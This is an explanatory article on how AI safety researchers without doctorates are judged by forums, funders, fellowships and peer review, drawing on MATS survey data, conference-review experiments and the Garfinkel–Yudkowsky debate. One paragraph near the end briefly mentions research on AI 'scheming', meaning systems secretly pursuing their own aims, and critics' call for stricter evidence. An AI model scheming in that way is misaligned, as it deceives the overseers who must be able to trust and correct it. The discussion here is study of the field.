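# The Standing of AI Safety Researchers Without Doctorates or Academic Posts

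## Researchers without doctorates or university posts in AI safety

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because a system pursues aims that nobody intended. It includes alignment, the work of making AI act in accordance with human values. Some researchers are university professors, and others are staff scientists at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many more have neither a doctorate nor a university post. They taught themselves the subject or learned it in a few months from a mentor, and they work at a nonprofit or at home.

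Researchers without doctorates or university posts are common in AI safety, though they would be unusual in chemistry or astronomy. Everyone who deals with them has to decide how seriously to take them. A researcher has standing when people who could decline choose to read, believe, hire, fund or consult her. Standing differs from a credential, which is a formal qualification that an institution vouches for, and in research is mostly a doctorate. It also differs from an academic appointment, which is a paid or honorary research post at a university.

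### Four groups under one label

The label "No PhD" covers people with no degree, people with a bachelor's or master's degree, and people who started a doctorate but didn't finish it. People who have a doctorate in a different subject but no academic post face some of the same doubts.

Few AI safety researchers have no degree. MATS, a selective fellowship programme in which people train for some months under a research mentor, reported that 3% of the 63 people in its winter 2023–24 cohort, or two people, had no college education. Anyone judging such a researcher can rely only on their work and what other people say about them.

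Far more researchers hold a bachelor's or master's degree. In the same cohort, 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college, and another 30% had at most a master's or were studying for one. Software engineering is a common route into the field. In its guide *AI safety technical research*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply right away for supporting roles in experimental research, even without a background in machine learning.

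People who left a doctorate are hard to identify in statistics because they report a master's or bachelor's as their highest degree. They may have done years of supervised research and lack only the doctorate itself. Leaving can also be gradual. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey of its former participants was about to join Anthropic and planned to "pause my PhD for the foreseeable future".

Physicists, mathematicians and others with a doctorate in their own subject have the credential, but an evaluator may doubt whether it carries over to AI safety. MATS told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate had postgraduate-level research experience, and gave mathematics and physics as example fields alongside computer science and machine learning. A physics doctorate therefore suited that programme, and some of its mentors would accept engineering experience in place of research experience.

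People assessing an author often rely on affiliation or track record in place of a degree. An affiliation is the institution listed beside the author's name, and a track record is past work or predictions that others can check. A person may have any one of the three without the others. An engineer with a bachelor's degree who joins a company's safety team gains a well-known affiliation but no new credential. One former MATS participant was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on unrelated topics at a university and thought about alignment in spare hours, so the university affiliation was not evidence of work on alignment. An independent researcher, who works without an employing institution on grants, savings or spare time, has no affiliation but may have a doctorate, a long list of checkable results, both or neither.

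### Why the field grew outside universities

Universities produced the first artificial neural networks and much of the mathematics that lets them learn. Alignment research instead grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Many of today's prominent researchers credit his essays on the risks of self-improving machines and his long Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field. Discussion took place on the web forum LessWrong and later also on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

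A few established academics took up AI safety. In a 2003 philosophy paper, Nick Bostrom at Oxford popularised the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Most of their colleagues did not follow. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compared the reaction to the wariness people feel towards someone trying to convert them. A student who wanted to write a thesis on alignment in those years had few professors to ask. Even after the field had begun to grow, 80,000 Hours told readers that there were probably no university courses on AI safety yet and that they would have to study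 by themselves.

Later researchers could have gone to a university but often didn't, in large part because of money and computing power. Less than a decade ago, training a language model took a handful of graphics processors, which a university laboratory could afford. By 2025, a leading model took more than 100,000. DeepMind and similar companies had been offering researchers time, resources and prestige for work on alignment since the early 2010s. They also pay much more than universities. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Krueger said that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models, though access varies within companies too, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

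People who wanted to avoid both a company's control over what they could publish and a university's pace could work at nonprofits, of which Redwood Research and Apollo Research are among the better known. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment work, so private donors paid for it. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. Some of that money went to individuals, who could live on a grant and do research without belonging to an institution.

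Speed was the other attraction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A doctorate takes four to six years, which seems very long to someone who expects machines with human-level abilities within two or three. 80,000 Hours disagrees that short timelines are a good general reason to skip a doctorate. Its advisers argue that a person's fit for a particular programme matters more than the delay, that good research can happen during a doctorate, and that a student who learns that time is short can drop out fairly easily. Both positions depend on what the person would otherwise do, and a software engineer with a job offer from a safety team has a better alternative than most students.

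Habit also kept some safety researchers outside universities from publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons they tended to give: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. These reasons reinforce one another, since people who don't write for those venues never learn how.

Transformer argues that all this reduced public trust in the field. Peer review, credentials and years of training are slow, but they are part of why people believe scientists, and a Pew survey found that a large majority of American adults are confident that scientists act in the public's interest. The survey asked about scientists in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how much trust safety researchers lose when the public doesn't recognise them as scientists.

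AI safety is no longer shut out of universities. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and most safety papers accepted at the big machine-learning conferences come from authors with no evident tie to the specialised safety organisations or their funders.

### How many people, and how many without a doctorate

80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people did technical work to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022. MATS, writing about its winter 2023–24 cohort, put the number of technical researchers at around 500. The best recent figure, from September 2025, is about 600 people working full-time on technical safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would be a little above 700 by autumn 2026.

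These numbers are rough. The 2025 total is based on a list of known organisations and guesses at the size of each from its staff pages and published output. It leaves out most university researchers who do relevant work without calling it safety, and it includes 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one of the center's members put the figure nearer 18. It also includes few independent researchers, though there are a fair number of them. Of the 72 former participants who answered the 2024 MATS survey, 29% were doing alignment research on their own, which is about 21 people from the early cohorts of a single programme.

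Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many people in the field lack a doctorate. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes about 125 alignment researchers by age, gender, politics, seniority and time in the field, but not by degree. The available data on degrees comes from MATS and covers the people it admitted, those who answered its survey afterwards and, in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), everyone who completed an application.

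| Group (number of people) | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows, winter 2023–24 (63) | 3% | 38% | 30% | 28% |
| Former fellows, 2024 survey (72) | – | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Applicants, cohort 6.0 (1,184) | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Applicants, cohort 7.0 (878) | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| Applicants, cohort 8.0 (1,454) | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Applicants, cohort 9.0 (1,296) | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% |

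The rows measure slightly different things. The figures for the winter 2023–24 fellows count students under the degree they were studying for, so the 28% includes people partway through a doctorate, and only 10% of the cohort had finished one. The survey of former fellows asked for the highest degree already earned, and fewer than half of those eligible replied.

From cohort 6.0 to 9.0, the share of MATS applicants with doctorates rose from 20% to 28%, while the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%. Yet the commentary MATS attached to these figures describes a pool drifting slowly towards people with fewer formal credentials. The doctoral share drops only in cohort 10.0, which ran in summer 2026. It falls to 8%, but the percentages for that cohort add up to just 75%, so the 8% is weak evidence of a trend.

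Most newcomers who pass through the best-known training programme have not completed a doctorate. This is limited evidence about the whole field, because newcomers are young. Berg and colleagues found that the majority of their respondents were under 30, and many people that age haven't had time to finish a doctorate. 80,000 Hours says that the "vast majority" of research leads, the people who propose projects and direct teams, have a doctorate, while many of those who carry out the projects don't need one. It gives no count to support that phrase, though experts from the field reviewed its guide. Most people who run AI safety research probably have a doctorate, while most people entering the field probably don't. The overall share lies somewhere in between and has not been measured.

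### Who does the judging

Gatekeeping means deciding, by any criterion, who may enter a venue, a job or a discussion. In AI safety, forum readers, private funders and fellowship programmes are usually the first to assess newcomers. Three other kinds of judge come later, and their decisions also matter outside the field.

Academic reviewers are researchers, normally unpaid, who assess papers submitted to conferences and journals. They can accept a paper at a large machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, which gives it a mark of approval that people in other fields recognise. Many conferences use double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors don't learn each other's names, so in principle an author's degrees don't affect the decision. Papers can also find readers without passing review, because most machine-learning researchers post theirs on arXiv, a public repository for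 papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Adam Gleave of the nonprofit FAR.AI told Transformer that by the time a conference opens, people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter. Acceptance still matters to researchers who are starting out. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

Employers can offer researchers more than anyone else can, including a salary, computing power, experienced colleagues, an affiliation and sometimes access to unreleased models. Universities are the strictest about credentials, since a professor needs a doctorate. Companies and nonprofits are more flexible. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that they learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a calibrated reference (a recommendation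 from someone whose past recommendations the employer can compare), than from credentials, interviews or publications. This helps a candidate without a degree only if she already knows someone whose recommendation employers trust. Without an offer, she can continue as an independent researcher, but doing so wears people down. One former MATS participant had been applying for safety jobs for years and now found living on short-term grants too stressful.

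Government bodies, unlike conferences and companies, hire researchers into public institutes, decide on visas, award public grants, and choose whom to invite to hearings or appoint to expert panels. Some of their posts require a particular degree, citizenship or security clearance, and an official who likes an applicant's work usually cannot waive the requirement.

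## What a doctorate tells a judge about a piece of work

Even where no rule requires a degree, a judge can treat one as evidence about the work. How much it should count depends mainly on how well the judge can assess the work directly.

### The norm that only the argument counts

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described universalism as one of the norms of science. Under this norm, scientists should test a claim against impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, religion or class of the person who made it, and scientific careers should be open to anyone with the talent. A doctorate fits this norm awkwardly because it is a fact about the person, but it also has some bearing on whether their claims are true, since people earn it by showing competence.

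*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave LessWrong readers a stricter form of the norm. In its example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener sensibly trusts the geologist far more. But if both then present equally good, full technical cases and the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

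Yudkowsky explained this with an idea from probability theory called screening off. A garden sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night, because the night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Similarly, true claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts come to believe the claims because they have seen those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, and a listener who has the whole argument no longer needs that evidence. In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

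Yudkowsky attached conditions to this. The listener must know enough to follow the argument, or it is only "impressive noises". Even a listener who can follow it should give the expert a little extra credit, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and because judging a step may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He said he would trust E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on probability, slightly more than himself if they both made the same statement about the subject, though he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

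An early commenter objected that these conditions rarely hold, since people seldom present full technical cases to an audience able to follow them, and what they do present is often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly evaluate an argument usually rely too much on authority. Seventeen years later another commenter argued the reverse, saying that one flaw can invalidate an argument, that a partial check may miss it, and that popular cranks do well with audiences who overrate their own understanding. Both were describing readers who follow only part of an argument, as people judging research usually do.

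### Two papers that read the same

A standard statistical model shows how such a reader should take a doctorate into account. Suppose that the quality of papers has a standard deviation of 1 point both among authors with doctorates and among authors without them, and that the judge believes papers by authors with doctorates are 1 point better on average. The judge's impression of a paper's quality after reading it has a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point.

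The judge's best estimate of a paper's quality is a weighted average of her impression and the group's average. The weight on her impression is the variance of quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of her error. Both variances are 1 here, so the weight is 0.5. Suppose the average paper scores 0 among authors without doctorates and 1 among authors with them, and one paper from each group strikes the judge as a 2. She should rate the first at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and the second at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Her ratings differ by half a point even though the papers impressed her equally, and she has reasoned correctly from what she believes.

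More reading shrinks the gap. Averaging four independent readings cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, which raises the weight on them to 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8 and leaves a gap of 0.2.

| What the judge has | Weight on the reading | Gap between papers that read the same | How much better the paper without a doctorate must read to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable reading | 0 | 1 | It cannot tie |
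| One reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four independent readings | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| A perfect reading | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows screening off. Yudkowsky's equation holds for someone who has the argument itself, which a reader with an error-prone impression of it does not quite have. The top row applies to an official who can't follow the mathematics, and also to anyone deciding whether to open the paper at all. A degree therefore has its largest effect before anyone has read the paper. This can perpetuate itself, since a researcher whom people skip gets few of the readings that would close the gap.

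### How noisy reading is in practice

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much expert readers disagree. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

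Seven years later, the two chairs reanalysed the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). They split each score into the quality that reviewers agree on, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With harshness and leniency removed, shared quality accounts for 1.28/(1.28+1.27), or half, of the variation in scores. A single conference review should therefore get almost exactly the weight of 0.5 that one reading has in the model.

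Averaging several reviews helps less than the model predicts. If three such reviewers made independent errors, the average scores of two committees should correlate at about 0.75, which is also the weight to give one committee's average. The correlation in 2014 was only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence simulated the conference with three reviewers per paper and also found more agreement than had occurred. Each simulated committee accepted a little over 60% of the other's choices, compared with the half they had observed. They noted that the difference was within the margin of error for such a small sample, and that their simulation left out the discussion before a decision.

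A larger trial makes chance a less convincing explanation. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the exercise with 882 papers from NeurIPS 2021, where most papers had about four reviewers. Reviewing was double-blind, so the disagreement came from reading the text. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. As before, about half of the papers accepted by one committee (50.6%) were rejected by the other. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. If a judge gives a committee's score that weight and assumes a 1-point gap between authors with and without doctorates, about 0.4 points of the gap would remain after a full committee had read the paper.

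Some of this disagreement was over papers that the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, had marked as able to go either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these cases as agreement, the inconsistent share fell to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. Disagreement was greatest among the highest-rated papers. If the conference had accepted only the papers chosen for a talk or a highlighted slot, the other committee would have turned down 88.8% of them. Judging work by reading it is therefore least reliable for the honours that would most help an unknown author.

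Reviewers are better at spotting weak work than strong work. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014, but they did find one for rejected papers. They also warned that consistent decisions need not be correct, since two committees that judged papers by counting references would agree perfectly. A shared prejudice about credentials would also make two committees agree more often.

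Reviewing at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, seems to be similarly noisy. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used 134,912 public reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that a paper's quality explains between 38% and 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. Huang also estimated that a second committee would reverse the decision on about 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. Huang is an independent researcher, and the preprint dates from October 2026, so few people can have checked it yet. The paper itself gives better reasons for caution than Huang's lack of an affiliation. Huang describes the headline numbers as exploratory, and reports that with four reviewers the method predicted 21.9% disagreement for NeurIPS 2021, where the experiment found 26.6% among papers that were not withdrawn.

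### Where the model can mislead

The 1-point gap is an assumption that the arithmetic doesn't test. If papers by authors without doctorates are just as good, a judge who assumes the gap and reads each paper once will underrate every one of them by half a point relative to the rest. Unlike a reviewer's random error, this mistake doesn't cancel out over many papers, because it always runs in the same direction.

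The gap between researchers with and without doctorates may also be much smaller among the people who apply than in the whole population. Suppose that authors in both groups submit only papers of quality 2 or better. The average submission is then about 2.4 for authors without doctorates and 2.5 for authors with them, so a difference of 1 point in the population shrinks to about 0.15 among submissions. Real authors are worse at judging their own papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS authors and found that the median author gave a paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, when roughly 26% were accepted. The gap could even widen if people outside universities have no adviser to tell them that a draft isn't ready. A fellowship programme or employer that has already selected candidates on their work narrows the gap again, and a judge who then applies the full discount for lacking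 a doctorate penalises them for a difference that the selection has largely removed.

Work by people without doctorates probably also varies more in quality, because the group includes beginners, experienced engineers and people who left a doctorate after years of research. If its spread is 2 points instead of 1, the variance is 4 and a single reading gets a weight of 4/(4+1) = 0.8. The paper from this group that reads as a 2 then gets an estimate of 1.6, slightly more than the 1.5 for the paper by an author with a doctorate. A judge who knows little about a group should therefore raise her estimate more when she reads good work from it.

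The model treats the judge's reading of the work and the author's degree as separate pieces of evidence. But a judge who knows about the degree while reading may find the same paragraph more convincing, and experiments have measured this prestige bias in peer review. If she then adjusts for the degree, she counts it twice. She can avoid this by reading the work before looking up the author.

### Judges who cannot read the work

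Many people who decide whether to fund or consult a researcher can't assess a technical paper. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He defined a novice as someone who has no opinions in the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them in judging the experts. He identified five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), and agreement from other experts.

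A novice learns less from the arguments than a trained reader does, because only a specialist can check many of the premises. She can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never has a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since a practised debater can have both without it.

Goldman showed that counting the experts on each side is risky. If expert X believes a claim, expert Y's agreement is evidence for it only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A follower who agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases multiplies a novice's odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.8 = 1, so even a thousand such followers should not change her view. This is a problem in AI safety, where many prominent researchers came to the subject through the same few essays.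 Goldman thought it extremely common for people in one field to have absorbed their views from the same third parties, so the problem applies to university departments too.

Goldman treated credentials as a form of appraisal by other experts. Examiners award a doctorate when they are satisfied that the student has mastered the methods and facts they regard as fundamental. Their approval, often given years earlier, does not show a novice whether they would accept the paper she is judging. The degree is most useful when a dispute falls within what they examined, and much less useful when the dispute is about whether the field's usual methods suit the question. Goldman also cited a critique of the mental health professions for having many credentials but doubtful scientific evidence of expertise.

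Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A safety researcher at an AI company has an obvious stake in its products appearing safe. A researcher funded by donors who worry about AI has a stake in AI appearing dangerous, and Goldman noted that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to protect its funding. Neither a doctorate nor the lack of one removes such a stake.

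Goldman thought that track records may be the novice's best evidence. They work because a statement that only specialists can judge today may become one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Even a novice who knows no astronomy can recognise that someone who repeatedly gets such things right must know something that others don't. Track records also help a novice check the other sources of evidence. A novice can trust a person's appraisals of other people more once some of them have proved right, much as employers rely on referees whose past recommendations were accurate.

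### Yudkowsky's track record

Yudkowsky is the obvious test of this method in AI safety. He developed much of the field's founding argument, has few of the usual credentials, and by 2022 was writing that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that readers should give this estimate no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject. His argument did not depend on the missing degree, and he remarked that some people were probably too dismissive of Yudkowsky because of it. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and objected only to trusting his confidence.

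Garfinkel offered six examples. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought that his small team would probably build a superhuman AI in about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a team that writes a self-improving program in a basement, with little computing power, and soon transforms the world. By the early 2010s he put the chance of catastrophe from AI at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps. He later relied on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational preferences to predict how advanced AI will behave, and which several researchers have since criticised. Garfinkel's last example was that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these failures into account.

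Only the predictions about nanotechnology and his own team's AI meet Goldman's standard, because anyone can confirm that both dates passed without the predicted events. Specialists still have to judge whether the arguments of the 2010s justified 50% and whether the coherence arguments fail, so a novice who counts these as errors is trusting Garfinkel's expertise. The 2008 debate falls in between. It is public knowledge that recent AI relies on enormous amounts of computing power, but it is not settled how this bears on a future self-improving system.

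Commenters criticized Garfinkel's choice of predictions as well as his conclusion. He had said that he picked poor predictions and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Critics replied that one could make such a list against almost anyone, that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned his opinions from before about 2002, and that he still held some of the listed views, so he could hardly be expected to call them mistakes. The list also lacks a comparison group. A fair test would score credentialed forecasters on the same questions, and Garfinkel noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

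One reply, from a fellow researcher who signed himself Richard, questioned whether accuracy was the right standard. He wrote that for people who open up a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with a cleaner record had never made a large claim. He would correct Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence but still give his overall picture considerable weight, because he thought the main use of deferring to someone is to learn which ideas deserve attention. He also thought that halving a confidence of 90% would seldom change a grant decision in such an uncertain field.

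Another commenter answered that the numbers matter a great deal. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic can matter in only one future out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the same work can matter in more than half. A funder choosing between the two causes therefore needs accurate probabilities, but a researcher looking for a topic may do better to follow an original thinker.

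In reflections posted after the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, because he had listed failures without weighing them against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and role in developing the arguments. He also said he should have explained how he chose the examples, and would add caveats to the one about coherence arguments or drop it. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and added that being first to take an idea seriously does not make someone the best judge of how likely it is. These concessions narrow his case, but the nanotechnology and 2001 forecasts are still evidence against taking Yudkowsky's confidence at face value.

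### Whether machine-learning training matters

A related dispute is whether people with no training in machine learning can reason well about future AI. The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is good evidence that the training helps. Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky's scenario reflected the AI of its day, when people improved a program by writing better code. Hanson argued that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and progress since then has depended heavily on both. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel replied that a short program might be enough to produce a human-level system but still need vast amounts of computing power to do it, which anyone who trains models for a living would know.

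The argument against relying on a machine-learning degree is that it covers existing systems, while the arguments about AI risk concern future ones. Someone trained in 2008 would have learned the methods of 2008. Hanson's view of computing power held up better, but he did not foresee anything like modern deep learning. Some of the central arguments are also not about machine learning. The coherence arguments start from a theorem in decision theory, so an economist or a philosopher may be better prepared to find the flaw in them than someone who builds language models.

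The two positions are compatible if the judge takes an argument one step at a time. A machine-learning doctorate is real evidence of competence on claims about what a training process tends to produce, and a critic who has never trained a model should get less benefit of the doubt there. On claims about what any rational agent would do, it is worth little more than a physics doctorate. Many arguments about AI risk contain both kinds of claim, so a judge who can't follow the steps needs advisers from more than one field.

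## How forums, private funders and fellowships judge newcomers

Yudkowsky's essays gave rise to LessWrong and gave AI safety a strict form of the norm of judging claims only by the arguments for them. If the field follows that norm anywhere, the most likely places are its own forums and the decisions of its private funders and fellowship programmes.

### A first post on LessWrong

A member of LessWrong's team reads every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. The team announced in LessWrong's *Rejected Content Section* that it lists the submissions it rejects on a public page, usually with a reason, so that anyone can check its decisions. Reviewing every first submission helps unknown authors because a degree counts most when nobody has read the work yet.

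LessWrong's moderators published their criteria in a guide for new users, and education isn't among them. A first post does better if it has a clear introduction, uses probabilistic reasoning, and responds to earlier arguments on the site. Strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Moderators hold newcomers' posts about AI to a higher standard, and may reject a post they don't find especially valuable if they also see no sign that its author has tried to understand the site's culture or values. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the team explained that many recent arrivals seemed to have come to discuss AI and not because they shared the site's standards of discussion.

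LessWrong moderators, like journal reviewers, expect authors to know earlier work, but much of that work was published on LessWrong itself. They strongly encourage people to read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on reasoning, which has about 400 posts even in its edited version. A student who knows the Sequences well has an advantage that may have little to do with the quality of her argument, since a machine-learning professor who has read none of them could write a sound post and still strike a moderator as an outsider. Authors may dispute views common on the site if they engage with the existing arguments for them.

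Readers vote on posts, and a user's vote counts for more if other people have voted favorably on that user's writing. People whose writing the community already likes therefore have more say over what it reads next. On comments, readers vote separately on whether they want to see more like them and whether they agree, which gives an unpopular but well-argued comment a chance of being seen. A newcomer who attacks the community's main assumptions probably still needs the approval of the voters most likely to hold them.

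Even so, a forum can give newcomers specific criticism of their ideas, which formal applications don't. In *Research Without Permission*, a woman with a background in technology products, relationship coaching and logistics described applying for two fellowships and for jobs at FAR.AI, Anthropic and OpenAI. She got none of them, and some applications went unanswered. Readers of her own blog encouraged her but rarely questioned her ideas. When she posted the same ideas on forums and chat groups for people interested in AI, strangers gave specific and sometimes critical responses, which she found far more useful. She had not yet found a collaborator or a job.

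### Text written with AI

Until March 2026, LessWrong's rules told authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. This was close to a ban in practice. When the moderators replaced the policy, they admitted that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones.

Authors must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially revised in a marked block that names the model, even if a person edited the text afterwards. They may still use a model for research, code and light editing without a label. The moderators also said that the software that automatically rejects suspected AI text would treat established users much like new ones, and that they would lower its threshold. They regard a post as testimony, so a reader who asks why an author is so sure of a claim shouldn't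 find out that the author never held it.

Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), objected that the rule seemed to cover his own writing. He often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it and then edits the result, and he worried that several of his widely read posts would have needed the label. The moderators checked the posts, found that the detector scored them zero, and told him they were fine. They also invited authors in his position to ask for permission before publishing.

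Newcomers start with less credibility. One moderator said he didn't trust the many new users who claim each day to stand behind their AI-assisted posts. He added that well-regarded users also misjudge how much of a text is their own, though less often. A moderator who believes this has a reason to examine newcomers more closely, so careful newcomers face extra scrutiny because of careless ones.

### Joining the Alignment Forum

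The Alignment Forum, which LessWrong's team launched in 2018, is much harder to join. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), it had about 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Even very good professional work on alignment is not enough for membership. The moderators are likely to invite someone only after several members have become excited about that person's writing. In 2021 the members came from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or collaborated with people there.

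An academic credential doesn't guarantee admission either. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a doctoral student who did interpretability research described applying three times without a reply. He got answers only because his co-author on a long review of the field was already a member and knew a moderator. He learned that the main route was to post on LessWrong and wait for an invitation. Since he wasn't a member, he couldn't reply on the Forum to comments on his own review. He thought getting one of his safety papers into an AI conference had been easier than joining the Forum, and he warned that a membership that depends so much on trust could look like an old boys' club.

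A moderator apologised and explained that the application form collected information for later rounds of invitations. The student's trouble with comments came from a software fault, which the moderator promised to fix. He defended the high bar for membership because members act as curators, and most people with posts on the Forum aren't members. Almost all the researchers his team had consulted before launching the Forum had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because the quality of such forums was so low.

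This is a reasonable defence of selective membership, but it does not explain why a stranger with relevant work heard nothing while a member's friend got answers. Later in 2021 the team let non-members submit posts directly, and promised a decision within three days and at least a sentence explaining any rejection. Rejected posts still appear on LessWrong. An author without contacts can therefore get a decision on a post, but becoming one of the people who make those decisions still depends on existing members.

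### How the field forms its shared views

Judges will more easily accept a newcomer's argument if they share its premises, so it matters how people in the field come to share them. Ahmed and co-authors studied this by treating AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They analysed how web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions help form that community. They argued that communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one, and that its recruiting and research reinforce each other. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models, and still reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time.

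The study describes a culture, so it can show how an idea travels from a forum to a job, but not how often the community turns away a good outsider. People may also share views because the same arguments convinced them separately, and an analysis of forums and papers can't easily distinguish that from conformity. When someone shared the abstract on LessWrong, the few replies were about its presentation. One commenter had trouble finding the main point, and another suggested formatting abstracts to make them easier to read.

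Other researchers have raised the same worry about work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. In a paper quoted by Transformer, they warned that a small, tight-knit, overlapping group of researchers who already expected very powerful AI soon might read too much into the behaviour they observed. These critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted stricter evidence for it. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. An evaluator who learned the subject on the same forums might also think those methods are original.

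### Grants to individuals

The private funders Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund both support independent researchers, according to Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS. He was speaking on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the start of 2026, and he encouraged people to send funders a proposal on anything that fascinated them deeply. Transformer's total for Coefficient Giving's spending on advanced AI combines nonprofits, universities and individuals, so it doesn't show how much has reached people without doctorates.

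The most detailed accounts of the applicant's side come from *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*. The interviews are several years old (one interviewee guessed that about 200 people worked on alignment at the time), and the interviewer warned that he hadn't chosen people at random. Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for the AI Safety Camp training programme, said it was hard to get funding without personal recommendations. He wanted a European research centre partly so that someone could assess people outside the British and American social circles.

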